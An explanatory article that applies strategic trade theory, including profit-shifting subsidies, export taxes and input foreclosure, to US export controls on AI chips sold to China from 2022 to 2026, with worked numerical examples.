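# When strategic trade theory justifies restricting AI compute to keep a national lead

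## Strategic trade theory, AI compute and the export controls on it

Strategic trade theory studies trade policy in industries where a few large firms compete and earn lasting profits. James Brander, Barbara Spencer, Paul Krugman and others developed it from the early 1980s, largely with aircraft and semiconductors in mind. Its best-known claim is that in such industries a government can sometimes raise national income by helping its own firms or hindering foreign ones.

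Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of a good or technology abroad or require a licence for it. These controls hinder foreign firms on a large scale. Some of the arguments for them are military, and others sound much like strategic trade theory.

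### Foreign progress, with and without rents

In the standard theory of trade, many firms sell each good at a price close to its cost, and a country gains when foreigners get better at making what it imports. Suppose a country imports 100 million shirts a year at $10 each. If foreign mills learn to make them for $8, competition forces the mills to pass on the saving, and the country pays $200 million less a year. Its own shirtmakers lose business, but their workers and machines can in time earn about as much in other industries.

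In standard trade theory, foreign progress can make a country poorer in one case, when it lowers the price of the goods that country exports. That case could apply to AI, which the United States mostly sells.

When a few firms earn rents, national income depends on which country's firm holds the market. A rent is profit beyond what it takes to keep capital and labour in an industry. Suppose a home firm earns $300 million a year in rent, $100 million from customers at home and $200 million from customers abroad. A foreign rival then catches up, and price competition eliminates the rent. Home customers save $100 million and the home firm loses $300 million, so the country is $200 million a year worse off, the amount of rent that foreign customers used to pay. (The sum leaves out any extra purchases customers make at the lower price.) Both the home government and the rival's therefore have a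 motive to interfere.

Rents normally attract new firms that compete them away, so the theory depends on conditions that make them last. One is economies of scale, where a firm's average cost falls as its output grows, usually because it spreads a large fixed cost over more units. Another is a learning curve, where a firm's unit cost falls as its cumulative output grows, so the firm that has made the most aircraft or chips tends to make them most cheaply. A third is a first-mover advantage, a benefit from being early that later entrants cannot cheaply copy, such as customers who have already built their software around the first product.

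The case for supporting an industry also depends on spillovers, which occur when knowledge gained by one firm lowers another firm's costs without payment. Spillovers that stay inside the country strengthen that case, but those that cross the border lower foreign rivals' costs and reduce the home country's lead.

### From chipmaking machines to models

AI models depend on a long chain of suppliers, and no country has all of them. The chain begins with the machines that make chips. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places the other main equipment makers in Japan (Tokyo Electron) and the United States (Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA). Cymer, an American company, makes the light sources inside lithography machines.

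American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year and finds that Nvidia's performance advantage is narrowing, though not by enough to shift the market much. Factories in Taiwan make most of the American-designed chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and South Korean firms make most of it. Chinese firms also compete, including Huawei with its Ascend chips, the chip factory SMIC and the memory maker ChangXin, but they trail the leaders.

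American and Chinese cloud companies own most of the large data centres, although the Gulf states are investing to gain a share. A May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates provided for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are their nearest rivals.

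Export controls came to focus on chips because they are physical objects with few suppliers. CNAS contrasts them with algorithms and know-how, which leak. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues, however, that developers now gain so much from better algorithms that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. The United States is in an odd position for a trade dispute because some American firms sell the chips while others compete with the foreign customers who want them. Washington also needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because they supply part of what it wants to withhold.

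### The controls, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022 Washington mostly restricted particular Chinese companies, most prominently Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule restricting whole classes of technology for all of China. The rule covered advanced computing chips, products for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) notes that it also limited the help "U.S. persons" could give to some Chinese chip factories. CSIS describes the 2022 controls as layered, withholding the chips themselves, the software and machines for making chips, and the components for building those machines.

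The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, so the company made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with a slower link between chips. In October 2023 the Bureau extended the rule to those versions by judging chips on total processing performance (roughly, operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip handles) and on performance density, which relates that score to the chip's size. Nvidia then made another chip for China, the H20, which had a weaker processor but fast memory. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes this sequence chip by chip.

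On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. According to the Bureau's summary (2024), the same rule extended American jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was the widest of the export controls. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries faced caps on total computing power, and larger purchases had to go through approved data centres. China, Russia, North Korea and others faced a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed American models. It never took full effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry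 and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The same administration tightened and then loosened controls on chip sales to China. In the spring of 2025 it required a licence for the H20. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the government received 25%.

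The government collects that cut through a tariff, proclaimed on 14 January 2026, that falls due when the chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan for a security review. Federal law bars fees connected with export licences, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it debatable whether the arrangement complies with the statutes.

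The licensing half took effect on 15 January 2026. For chips up to about the H200's level, the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), include these:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
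- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The buyer must screen its own remote users.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Actual sales have been lower than the rule allows. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by early December 2026, though it still made $2.4 billion in the latest quarter from less advanced chips sold there.

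By then a Chinese company could also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in a data centre in another country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals roughly 570 chips at the January rule's cap of 21,000 units per chip, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training.

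The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve such Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Congress, meanwhile, wants to write limits into statute. Its vehicle is the annual defence authorisation act, which lawmakers treat as a bill that must pass. In July 2026 word came that three export-control bills would go into the Senate's version, and the Chinese embassy, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The push gained force in November, after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China,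 an allegation Beijing denies. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the measures. Faisal describes his as the last approval they needed to join the package, and gives their terms:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it has its own provisions on remote access.
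- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls.

None of this was law in early December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, guessed in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65%.

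### What restriction is for

Defenders of these controls have at least three aims, which can justify opposite policies. They sometimes cite several in the same paragraph. CNAS, for example, describes a consensus that the country leading in AI will gain scientific breakthroughs, military and intelligence capabilities, and economic competitiveness.

One aim of a control is higher national income. By this measure, a control succeeds if Americans end up with more goods and services than they would have had without it. The calculation has to weigh the profit that American firms lose on chips they no longer sell against the rents that American AI developers keep because their rivals are weaker. Officials do pay attention to the lost profit. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists, as one element of the December 2024 package, allowing China to keep buying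 less advanced technology to limit the damage to American firms' revenue.

The official purpose of the export controls is military security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) presented the October 2023 rule as a way to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its armed forces in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. Under this test, blocking a sale can be justified even if the sale would be profitable.

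A lead can also be measured as time ahead of a rival. Chatham House describes the policy as an attempt to slow Chinese AI and give the United States longer to advance its own. The natural unit for this kind of lead is months, and the AI Overwatch Act states its ban in months. A lead may serve income or security, but people can also value it for its own sake or because it gives them time to be careful.

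Each aim implies a different way to judge the H200 decision. A government that cared only about income would compare Nvidia's margin plus the government's 25% cut with what American AI developers stood to lose to better-equipped Chinese rivals. One that cared about the lead would want something like the 50% volume cap, regardless of the margin. Military planners would focus mainly on who uses the chips.

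Strategic trade theory directly addresses only national income. Its models add up profits, consumer gains and government revenue. They leave out military security, and a technological lead counts in them only for the profit it brings. A control can therefore fail the theory's test and still be worthwhile, but the theory can still be used to estimate its net cost. If a ban cost $10 billion a year in lost chip profits and protected $4 billion a year in rents, the country would be paying a net $6 billion a year for security or a longer lead.

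## How a government can shift profits to its own firms

James Brander and Barbara Spencer published the standard model of profit-shifting in 1985. In their model, a home firm and a foreign firm make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Because the product has no customers at home, the home country's income from the industry is its firm's profit minus any subsidy the government pays the firm. "Strategic" here means that each firm must allow for the other's choices. Spencer and Brander (2008) point out in *Strategic trade policy* that the word does not refer to military objectives.

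The government first promises the home firm a subsidy on each unit it exports. Both firms learn of the promise and then simultaneously choose how much to produce. The price settles at whatever level sells the combined output.

### The model in numbers

Suppose the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit on sale, and each unit costs $40 to make. If the home firm makes x units and the rival makes y, the home firm earns 60 − x − y dollars on each. Making one more unit earns that margin but lowers the price of the other x units by $1, so the firm gains by expanding until its margin falls to x dollars. Its best output is therefore (60 − y)/2. By the same reasoning, the rival makes (60 − x)/2.

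Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 20 units. The price is then $60, and each firm earns $20 on each of its 20 units, or $400. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, after Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 analysed how firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

If the home government promises its firm a subsidy of $15 a unit, the firm's cost is in effect $25, so its best output rises to (75 − y)/2, while the rival's rule stays the same. The home firm then makes 30 units and the rival 15, and the price falls to $55. The home firm earns $30 a unit, or $900, of which $450 comes from taxpayers. The table also shows a subsidy twice as large.

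| Subsidy per unit | Home sales | Rival sales | Price | Home income after paying the subsidy | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $60 | $400 | $400 |
| $15 | 30 | 15 | $55 | $450 | $225 |
| $30 | 40 | 10 | $50 | $400 | $100 |

At $15 the home country gains $50 and the rival loses $175. Customers in the third country gain about $213 from the lower price, so the three countries together gain about $88.

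A small subsidy pays because the home firm starts at its most profitable output, where expanding slightly costs it almost nothing. Meanwhile, the rival cuts its output by one unit for every $3 of subsidy, and each unit cut keeps the price $1 higher than it would otherwise be. As the subsidy grows, the home firm overproduces more, and at $30 the loss from overproducing cancels the whole gain.

Brander (1995), in *Strategic Trade Policy*, gives a formula for the best subsidy in any example of this kind. If the price is a minus total output, and unit costs are c at home and d abroad, the best subsidy is a/4 − c/2 + d/4. Here that is 25 − 20 + 10, or $15. It falls to $10 if the home firm's cost is $50 and rises to $20 if the cost is $30. Brander concludes that firms that need help to compete are the worst candidates for a subsidy.

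### Why the rival has to believe the promise

Without a subsidy, the home firm can't gain by announcing that it will make 30 units. If the rival believed the announcement, it would make 15, and the home firm would earn $450 by making 30. But once the rival had settled on 15, the home firm could earn $506 by making 22.5 instead. The rival can work this out, so it ignores the announcement, and both firms still make 20.

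The subsidy changes the home firm's most profitable output. At an effective cost of $25 a unit, its best reply to the rival's 15 units is to produce 30. A lump sum of $450, paid whatever the firm produced, would leave both firms at 20 units. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders in the same country, so the national gain comes entirely from the rival cutting back.

A secret subsidy would therefore fail, because the rival would go on making 20 units. The home firm would make 27.5, and the price would fall to $52.50. The country would earn about $344, less than it would with no policy.

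The government also has a motive to break its promise. Once the rival has committed to 15 units, the country would do better if the government dropped the subsidy and the home firm cut its output to 22.5. A rival that expects this will not limit its own output. American policy on AI chips has been a weak commitment by this standard, as the 2025 reversal over Nvidia's H20 showed.

Firms can also take advantage of a subsidy by acting before the government sets its size. Brander describes a 1987 model by Carmichael, who cited testimony from a former chairman of the US Export-Import Bank, the agency that finances American exports. The former chairman said that exporters such as Boeing set their prices before the bank decides how much to subsidise the foreign buyer. In Carmichael's model, the exporter raises its price because it knows the government will offset the increase dollar for dollar,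 and the country would lose nothing by abolishing the programme. Grossman and Maggi (1997) argue in *Free Trade vs. Strategic Trade* that firms may similarly build too much capacity or do too much research to win a larger subsidy, so a government may do better to commit to free trade even where it could shift profits.

### A market with room for one aircraft maker

A subsidy can gain a country more when firms must pay development costs, because it can keep a rival out of the market. Suppose each firm must also spend $300 on designing the product. Without a subsidy, both firms enter and each clears $100. If the home government promises its subsidy of $15 a unit before either firm has spent anything, the rival stays out, because it can expect only $225 from its sales, less than the design would cost. The home firm then has the market to itself, and the country clears about $544 after paying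 for the subsidy and the design.

*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman 1987) reduces the argument to a decision about entry. Boeing and Airbus each consider building a 150-seat aircraft, entirely for export, in a market that can support only one of them. Aircraft suit the example because economies of scale in the industry are enormous relative to demand (Irwin and Pavcnik 2001, *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*).

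The table gives each firm's profit before any subsidy. The equal-cost columns are Krugman's numbers. The others come from a textbook variation, Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, in which Boeing can build the aircraft more cheaply. The textbook's figures are in millions of dollars.

| Who builds | Equal costs: Boeing | Equal costs: Airbus | Boeing cheaper: Boeing | Boeing cheaper: Airbus |
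|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Boeing only | 100 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| Airbus only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal costs, whichever firm commits first keeps the other out, and Krugman assumes that Boeing has the head start. Europe then promises Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus now makes 5 even if both firms build, so it will certainly go ahead. Boeing can see that it would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, including the 10 from taxpayers, and Europe is 100 better off. The expected gain is smaller if Airbus might have won the market anyway, and by Spencer and Brander's reasoning it halves if the odds were even.

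When Boeing has the cost advantage, it makes 5 even against a subsidised Airbus, so it stays in the market. Airbus still enters, because the textbook's subsidy of 25 turns its loss of 5 into a profit of 20. Europe has then paid 25 to earn 20, a net loss of 5. Without Boeing's cost advantage, the same subsidy gives Europe a net gain of 100, and only Boeing's payoffs differ between the two cases.

Applied to AI, the entry argument requires that Chinese developers with fewer or worse chips leave the market or never enter it. The argument is much weaker if they keep competing at a disadvantage.

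### Price competition and the case for a tax

In Brander and Spencer's model, firms choose quantities. Eaton and Grossman found in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986) that when firms choose prices instead (Bertrand competition), the best policy is generally a tax on the home firm's exports.

An example with the same starting point shows why. In it, the two products differ slightly, so the more expensive one keeps some of its customers. Each firm sells 20 units if their prices are equal, and a firm loses one sale to its rival for every dollar it charges above the rival's price. Each unit again costs $40. Each firm does best by charging $60 and makes a $400 profit.

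If the home government pays its firm $15 a unit, the firm cuts its price to $50 and the rival responds with $55. The home firm sells 25 units, but the country makes only $10 on each, or $250 in all. A tax of $15 a unit has the opposite effect. The home firm raises its price to $70, the rival follows to $65, and the home firm sells only 15 units. The country makes $30 on each, counting the tax revenue, or $450 in all. The rival makes even more, $625, and both gains come from the higher prices customers pay.

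The reversal comes from how the rival responds. When firms choose quantities, a rival that expects the home firm to produce more will produce less, but when they choose prices, a rival that expects the home firm to charge less will cut its own price. With price competition, the home country therefore gains by making its firm less aggressive, and the tax does this by making the firm's promise of a high price credible.

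A government therefore has to know which kind of competition it faces. In these examples, a $15 subsidy gains $50 under quantity competition and loses $150 under price competition, so a government would have to be more than 75% confident of quantity competition to expect a gain. Brander sees no general reason to think price competition is less realistic, and accepts that even the direction of the best policy may be hard to determine.

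### Where the gain can leak away

A firm that the government favours may take resources from other firms that also earn rents. Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman modelled this in 1986. In their model, as Brander summarises it, several industries each have one home firm and one foreign rival, and all the home firms hire from the same limited pool of scientists.

Suppose a country has 40 scientists and two industries like the one in the quantity example, each needing one scientist per unit. A subsidy that draws ten scientists into one industry raises that industry's output to 30 and the country's income from it to $450. The other industry's output falls to 10, its foreign rival expands to 25, and the country's income from it drops to $250. The country's total income falls by $100. If firms can replace some scientists with other workers, there is still a case for a subsidy, but a weaker one.

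The case for a subsidy also depends on the number of home firms. Suppose two home firms face one foreign firm in the original example, with no subsidy. Each makes 15 units, so the home country sells 30 and earns $450, the same income the best subsidy produced with one home firm. Any subsidy would now reduce that income. With three home firms, competition among them raises their combined output to 36, and the country earns $432. A tax of $5 a unit would bring their output back to 30 and income back to $450. In this example, a subsidy raises national income only if home firms do not outnumber foreign ones. This matters for American AI policy because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other as well as with Chinese developers.

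The rent may also disappear because new firms enter. Krugman credits this objection to Ignatius Horstmann and James Markusen, and quotes Dixit's version, "Where's the rent?" Suppose that entering the market in the quantity example costs only $100. Five firms will enter and make 10 units each, and their profits will just cover the entry cost. If the home government then pays its firms $10 a unit, home firms replace all the foreign ones. Six home firms share the market, the price falls from $50 to $40, and they also just break even. The country has spent $600 to capture an industry that earns no rent, and the benefit has gone to foreign customers through the lower price.

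The taxes that fund a subsidy discourage work and investment. Brander cites estimates that each dollar of public money costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56. At the low end, the best subsidy in the quantity example falls from $15 to about $5, and the gain falls from $50 to about $8. If each dollar costs more than $1.33, the best policy is a tax. An export control avoids this problem because it uses no tax money, but it can cost the country profitable chip sales.

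Some of the profit may go to foreign shareholders. If they own a tenth of the home firm, the $15 subsidy leaves the country no better off than no subsidy. Foreign suppliers can take a share as well. Ishikawa and Spencer (1999), in *Rent-shifting export subsidies with an imported intermediate product*, ask whether a Korean subsidy for Samsung's electronics exports would benefit Samsung or the Japanese firms that sold it components. They find that if demand is linear, as in the examples here, and a single foreign firm supplies the input, the best policy is a tax instead of a subsidy. American chip designers depend on Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, which puts them in a position somewhat like Samsung's.

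### Krugman's verdict and the defenders' reply

Krugman accepted the argument in principle but doubted it would work in practice. A real government does not know the numbers in the table or how Boeing would respond to its policy, and economists have no reliable model of how a few large firms behave towards each other. To pick the right industry, the government must also know what other industries would lose. Some industries have little profit to shift anyway. Reimer and Stiegert (2006), in *Imperfect Competition and Strategic Trade Theory*, found that many international food and farm markets have only a few sellers, yet markups over cost tend to be small.

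Krugman also argued that subsidies and trade restrictions bring large benefits to small groups and spread the costs thinly over everyone else, so the winners lobby harder and are better informed. Other governments may retaliate too. He thought it unrealistic to expect the Commerce Department, which now writes the chip rules, to ignore special interests while writing detailed policy for many industries.

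Krugman concluded that free trade had shifted "from optimum to reasonable rule of thumb". His conclusion depends on the gains from intervention being small, and he conceded that if they were large, it would be hard to argue against making some effort to capture them. His case against intervention is therefore weaker for an industry with very large and lasting rents, which some people expect frontier AI to become.

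Defenders of the theory reply that the objections mostly change which policy is best without refuting the basic insight. Brander argues that when firms' profits depend on each other's choices, a government can often alter the outcome by committing to a policy first, though the right policy is very sensitive to the details. Spencer and Brander add that their theory explains why each government is tempted to subsidise, and hence why trade agreements that restrain all of them are valuable.

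The case for some policies also holds when firms compete on price instead of quantity. Spencer and Brander's 1983 paper *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* applied the argument to research. A research subsidy commits the home firm to more research and lower costs, and the foreign firm responds by cutting its own research and exports. According to Brander, Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger later allowed for uncertain research results and found that when research lowers a firm's expected costs without changing how uncertain those costs are, more research by one firm leads the other to do less, whether they compete on price or quantity. Research subsidies may also attract scientists from abroad, which partly answers Dixit and Grossman's objection.

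In 1996, Giovanni Maggi found a similar result for capacity, using a model in which firms first build capacity and then compete on price. Ishikawa and Spencer note that the best export policy shifts from a subsidy to a tax as capacity limits loosen, but that capacity subsidies never reduce home income.

AI developers use compute for research and to serve customers, so compute policy affects their choices about research and capacity, where the theory's advice is most stable. But that advice is for a government that pays for its own firm's research or capacity. An export control instead denies capacity to the rival, and the home country gives up the profit on the chips it would have sold.

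## How withholding an input can raise or lower national income

Compute is an input to AI development, so a ban on selling it abroad is a form of foreclosure, which means refusing to sell a rival an input it needs. Spencer and Jones (1992), in *Trade and protection in vertically related markets*, point out that countries rich in oil, bauxite or timber often restrict exports of the raw material so that local processors can sell more of the finished product. Such a country gives up profit on the input in the hope of earning more on the finished product.

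### Cutting off a rival's chips

In the earlier quantity example, the home firm and its rival each sell 20 units at $60 and earn $400. Suppose the product is an AI service, each unit needs one chip, and only the home country makes chips. The rival then buys 20 chips, and the home country's profit on each is the chip margin. The home firm gets its own chips at cost, and each firm's total cost is still $40 a unit.

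If the home government bans the sales and the rival has no other source of chips, the rival has to leave the market. The home firm then makes 30 units, charges $70 and earns $900. The country gains $500 on models and loses the margin on 20 chips, so the ban raises national income if the margin is below $25 a chip.

If the rival can make its own chips for $15 more per unit, it stays in the market and sells 10 units, while the home firm sells 25 at $65 and earns $625. The country then gains only $225 on models, so the ban raises national income only if the chip margin is below $11.25. In general, when the substitute adds s dollars to the rival's unit cost, the ban raises national income if the margin is below 2s/3 + s²/180. This formula holds until s reaches $30, when the rival leaves the market. With a substitute that costs only $5 more, the break-even margin is about $3.50.

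The government could instead allow the sales but tax them at $15 a chip. If the chipmaker adds the whole tax to its price, the rival is as badly off as when it made its own chips at $15 more. The rival sells 10 units and the home firm earns $625. The country also collects $150 in tax and keeps its margin on 10 chips, so national income is higher with the tax than with untaxed sales whenever the margin is below $37.50. The table gives national income from chips and models together.

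| Policy | Rival's sales | Home profit on models | Income if chip margin is $10 | Income if $20 | Income if $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell freely | 20 | $400 | $600 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Ban, rival has no substitute | 0 | $900 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Ban, substitute costs $15 more | 10 | $625 | $625 | $625 | $625 |
| Tax of $15 a chip | 10 | $625 | $875 | $975 | $1,075 |

If the rival has no substitute, the ban beats this tax only if the margin is below $12.50. But if the rival has its own chips that cost $15 more, a tax just under $15 beats the ban at any margin, because it raises the rival's costs almost as much and also brings in revenue.

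Raising a rival's costs increases the home firm's profits under both quantity and price competition, whereas an export subsidy helps under quantity competition and hurts under price competition. In the price example, a rival that pays $15 more per unit raises its price to $70. The home firm raises its own to $65, sells 25 units and again earns $625. A government that is unsure how AI firms compete can therefore expect higher costs for the foreign rival to raise home profits.

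The break-even margins depend on where the withheld chips go. If the home firm paid the same margin as the rival, it would buy ten more chips after the ban, the chipmaker would lose ten sales instead of 20, and the break-even margin would double to $50. If factories cannot fill all their orders, a chip refused to the rival goes to another buyer and the country loses almost nothing. AI chips were that scarce for a few years, and the January 2026 rule's condition that exports must not delay American orders makes sense only if they may be that scarce again.

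### When a supplier sells to its rival

A firm may decide for itself, without government direction, whether to cut off a rival's supply of an input. *Vertical Foreclosure and International Trade Policy* (Spencer and Jones, 1991) analyzes when it will do so. In the model, a vertically integrated supplier makes both the input and the final product, and it makes the input more cheaply than its rival can. The supplier first sets a price for the input, and then both firms choose how much of the final product to sell in the rival's home market. The model was motivated by the memory-chip shortage of the 1980s, when Japanese firms that also made computers supplied most of the world's memory chips.

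The supplier has to compare its profit from selling the input with the profit it loses in the final market when the rival produces more. Suppose demand is as before and the input, which costs the supplier $40 a unit, is the only cost of production. If the rival has no other source, the supplier earns $900 by refusing to sell. If it sold the input at $64, the rival would buy four units and the supplier would earn $96 on them, but its profit on the final product would fall to $784, for a total of $880. No other price would earn the supplier more than refusing.

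An import tariff on the final product can make selling the input to the rival more profitable than refusing, because the supplier pays the tariff on finished goods but not on inputs. With a tariff of $15 a unit, the supplier earns about $506 if it refuses and about $551 if it sells six inputs at $68.50 each. Spencer and Jones show that when the rival has no source of its own, even a very small tariff makes the supplier sell it some of the input.

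If the country buying an input sets a tariff so high that the supplier sells no finished goods there, withholding the input protects no sales in that market. This applies to AI to the extent that China keeps American models out. Chips sold to Chinese developers who serve only Chinese customers then take no business from American developers, so the income case for withholding chips has to rest on competition in other countries.

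A rival's own chip supply can strengthen or weaken the case for withholding chips. Suppose the rival's factory can make exactly ten chips. If the supplier refuses to sell, the rival makes ten units and the supplier makes 25, earning $625. The rival would pay at most $55 for an eleventh chip, which would give the supplier a margin of $15. But the rival's extra unit would lower the price of each of the supplier's 25 units by $1, a loss of $25, so the supplier refuses.

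If the rival's factory can instead make any number of chips at $55 each, a refusal still leaves the rival making ten units and the supplier earning $625. But the supplier can now offer chips at just under $55. The rival then stops making its own and buys ten, its costs and output barely change, and the supplier earns nearly $150 more. A fixed stock of home-made chips therefore strengthens the motive to refuse, while a factory that can expand easily weakens it. For policy towards China, how fast Chinese chipmakers could expand may matter more than how many chips they make now.

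Spencer and Jones conclude that in many cases a high-cost firm need not fear being cut off completely by a low-cost rival, though it will probably pay a high price for the input and will rarely overcome its cost disadvantage by buying it. They say their results are not meant for direct use in policy, partly because active trade policy invites wasteful lobbying.

Spencer and Jones (1992) compared an integrated supplier with an independent one that sells only the input, and found that the independent supplier charges less. Nvidia is closer to the independent supplier, because its main business is selling chips to firms that make models. In the $40 example, an independent chipmaker would charge $55 and sell ten chips, while an integrated one would sell none. The independent chipmaker charges less because it has no reason to count the profit that home model developers lose when it supplies their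 rival.

A government has a reason to count the effect of input exports on the profits of domestic firms that make the final product. Spencer and Jones treat an integrated firm's choice as a stand-in for the best export restriction a government could set if it could not also tax or subsidise the final product. The income case for a chip control therefore depends partly on chipmakers and model developers being separate companies. An integrated supplier would already charge the right price for the input, and Spencer and Jones's 1991 paper finds no case for taxing the input alone.

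### Selling so that the rival does not make its own

Making advanced chips requires a large upfront investment. Rodrik and Yoon (1989), in *Strategic Trade Policy When Domestic Firms Compete Against Vertically Integrated Rivals*, studied a firm that must either develop an input itself or buy it from a foreign rival. They found that under reasonable cost assumptions the rival always sells the input, unless refusing would let it monopolise the final market.

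Suppose the buyer has to spend $36 on designing a chip, which it can then make for $55 a unit. If the supplier refuses to sell, the buyer designs the chip and earns a profit of $64 after the design cost, and the supplier earns $625. If the supplier instead offers chips at $58, the buyer makes eight units and also earns $64, so it gains nothing by designing its own. The supplier earns $676 on the final product and $144 on chips, for a total of $820. If the design cost more than $100, the buyer could not recover it, so the supplier would do best to refuse and earn $900 as a monopolist. Whether the supplier should refuse therefore depends on whether the buyer would develop the chip if cut off.

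The buyer's government can exploit the supplier's wish to keep its customer. In Rodrik and Yoon's model, the supplier bears the full tariff on the imported input, because passing it on would push the buyer into making its own. The government can also promise to subsidise the development of the buyer's own input. The best promise is larger than the full development cost, and the government never has to pay it. In the example, a promise of $80 would let the buyer make a $144 profit by designing its own chip, so the supplier has to cut its price from $58 to $52 to keep the order. The supplier still earns $720, more than if it refused.

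The argument for selling chips to China is much the same. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). On this view, each Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale away from Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker and leaves that company less money to improve its own chips.

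Beijing has considered more than cost in deciding whether Chinese firms may buy American chips. After Washington reopened sales of the H20 in 2025, the Chinese government barred the chip and told local firms to favour Huawei's, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some experts saw the ban as a bargaining tactic to get better chips, according to the same post. In January 2026, days after Washington approved the H200, Chinese customs told agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy it "unless necessary", according to a Reuters report summarised in Fintool's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Imports Days After US Approval* (2026).

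Rodrik and Yoon's model gives some support to the bargaining interpretation. In the model, a buyer gets better terms by threatening to develop an input itself, and the H200 was a much better offer than the H20. But China may instead want its own chip industry at almost any price, in which case American sales still earn money but do little to discourage Chinese chipmakers.

The buyer also has to be able to rely on the offer. Rodrik and Yoon's supplier sets a price and keeps to it. When Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why or for how long, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Washington's reversals add to the uncertainty. Spencer and Jones observe that when a supplier country might restrict an input, firms elsewhere have much more reason to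 secure their own supply. A Chinese developer that expects another cut-off may therefore buy domestic chips even when Nvidia's are cheaper and better, which would remove most of the deterrent effect of selling.

### The government's cut of Nvidia's sales

As CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) points out, the US government's 25% cut of H200 sales to China is effectively an export fee. It works like the $15 tax in the chip-margin example, except that the example assumes the chipmaker passes the whole tax on to the rival.

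If Nvidia absorbs the fee instead, Chinese developers pay the same price as before. The money moves from Nvidia's shareholders to the US Treasury, and American model developers gain nothing. In the example, an independent chipmaker with no competitors would absorb half of the tax. If a Chinese chip limits what buyers will pay, Nvidia has to absorb more, and in the extreme case all of it, like the supplier in Rodrik and Yoon's model. So as Chinese chips improve, the fee handicaps Chinese developers less and costs Nvidia more.

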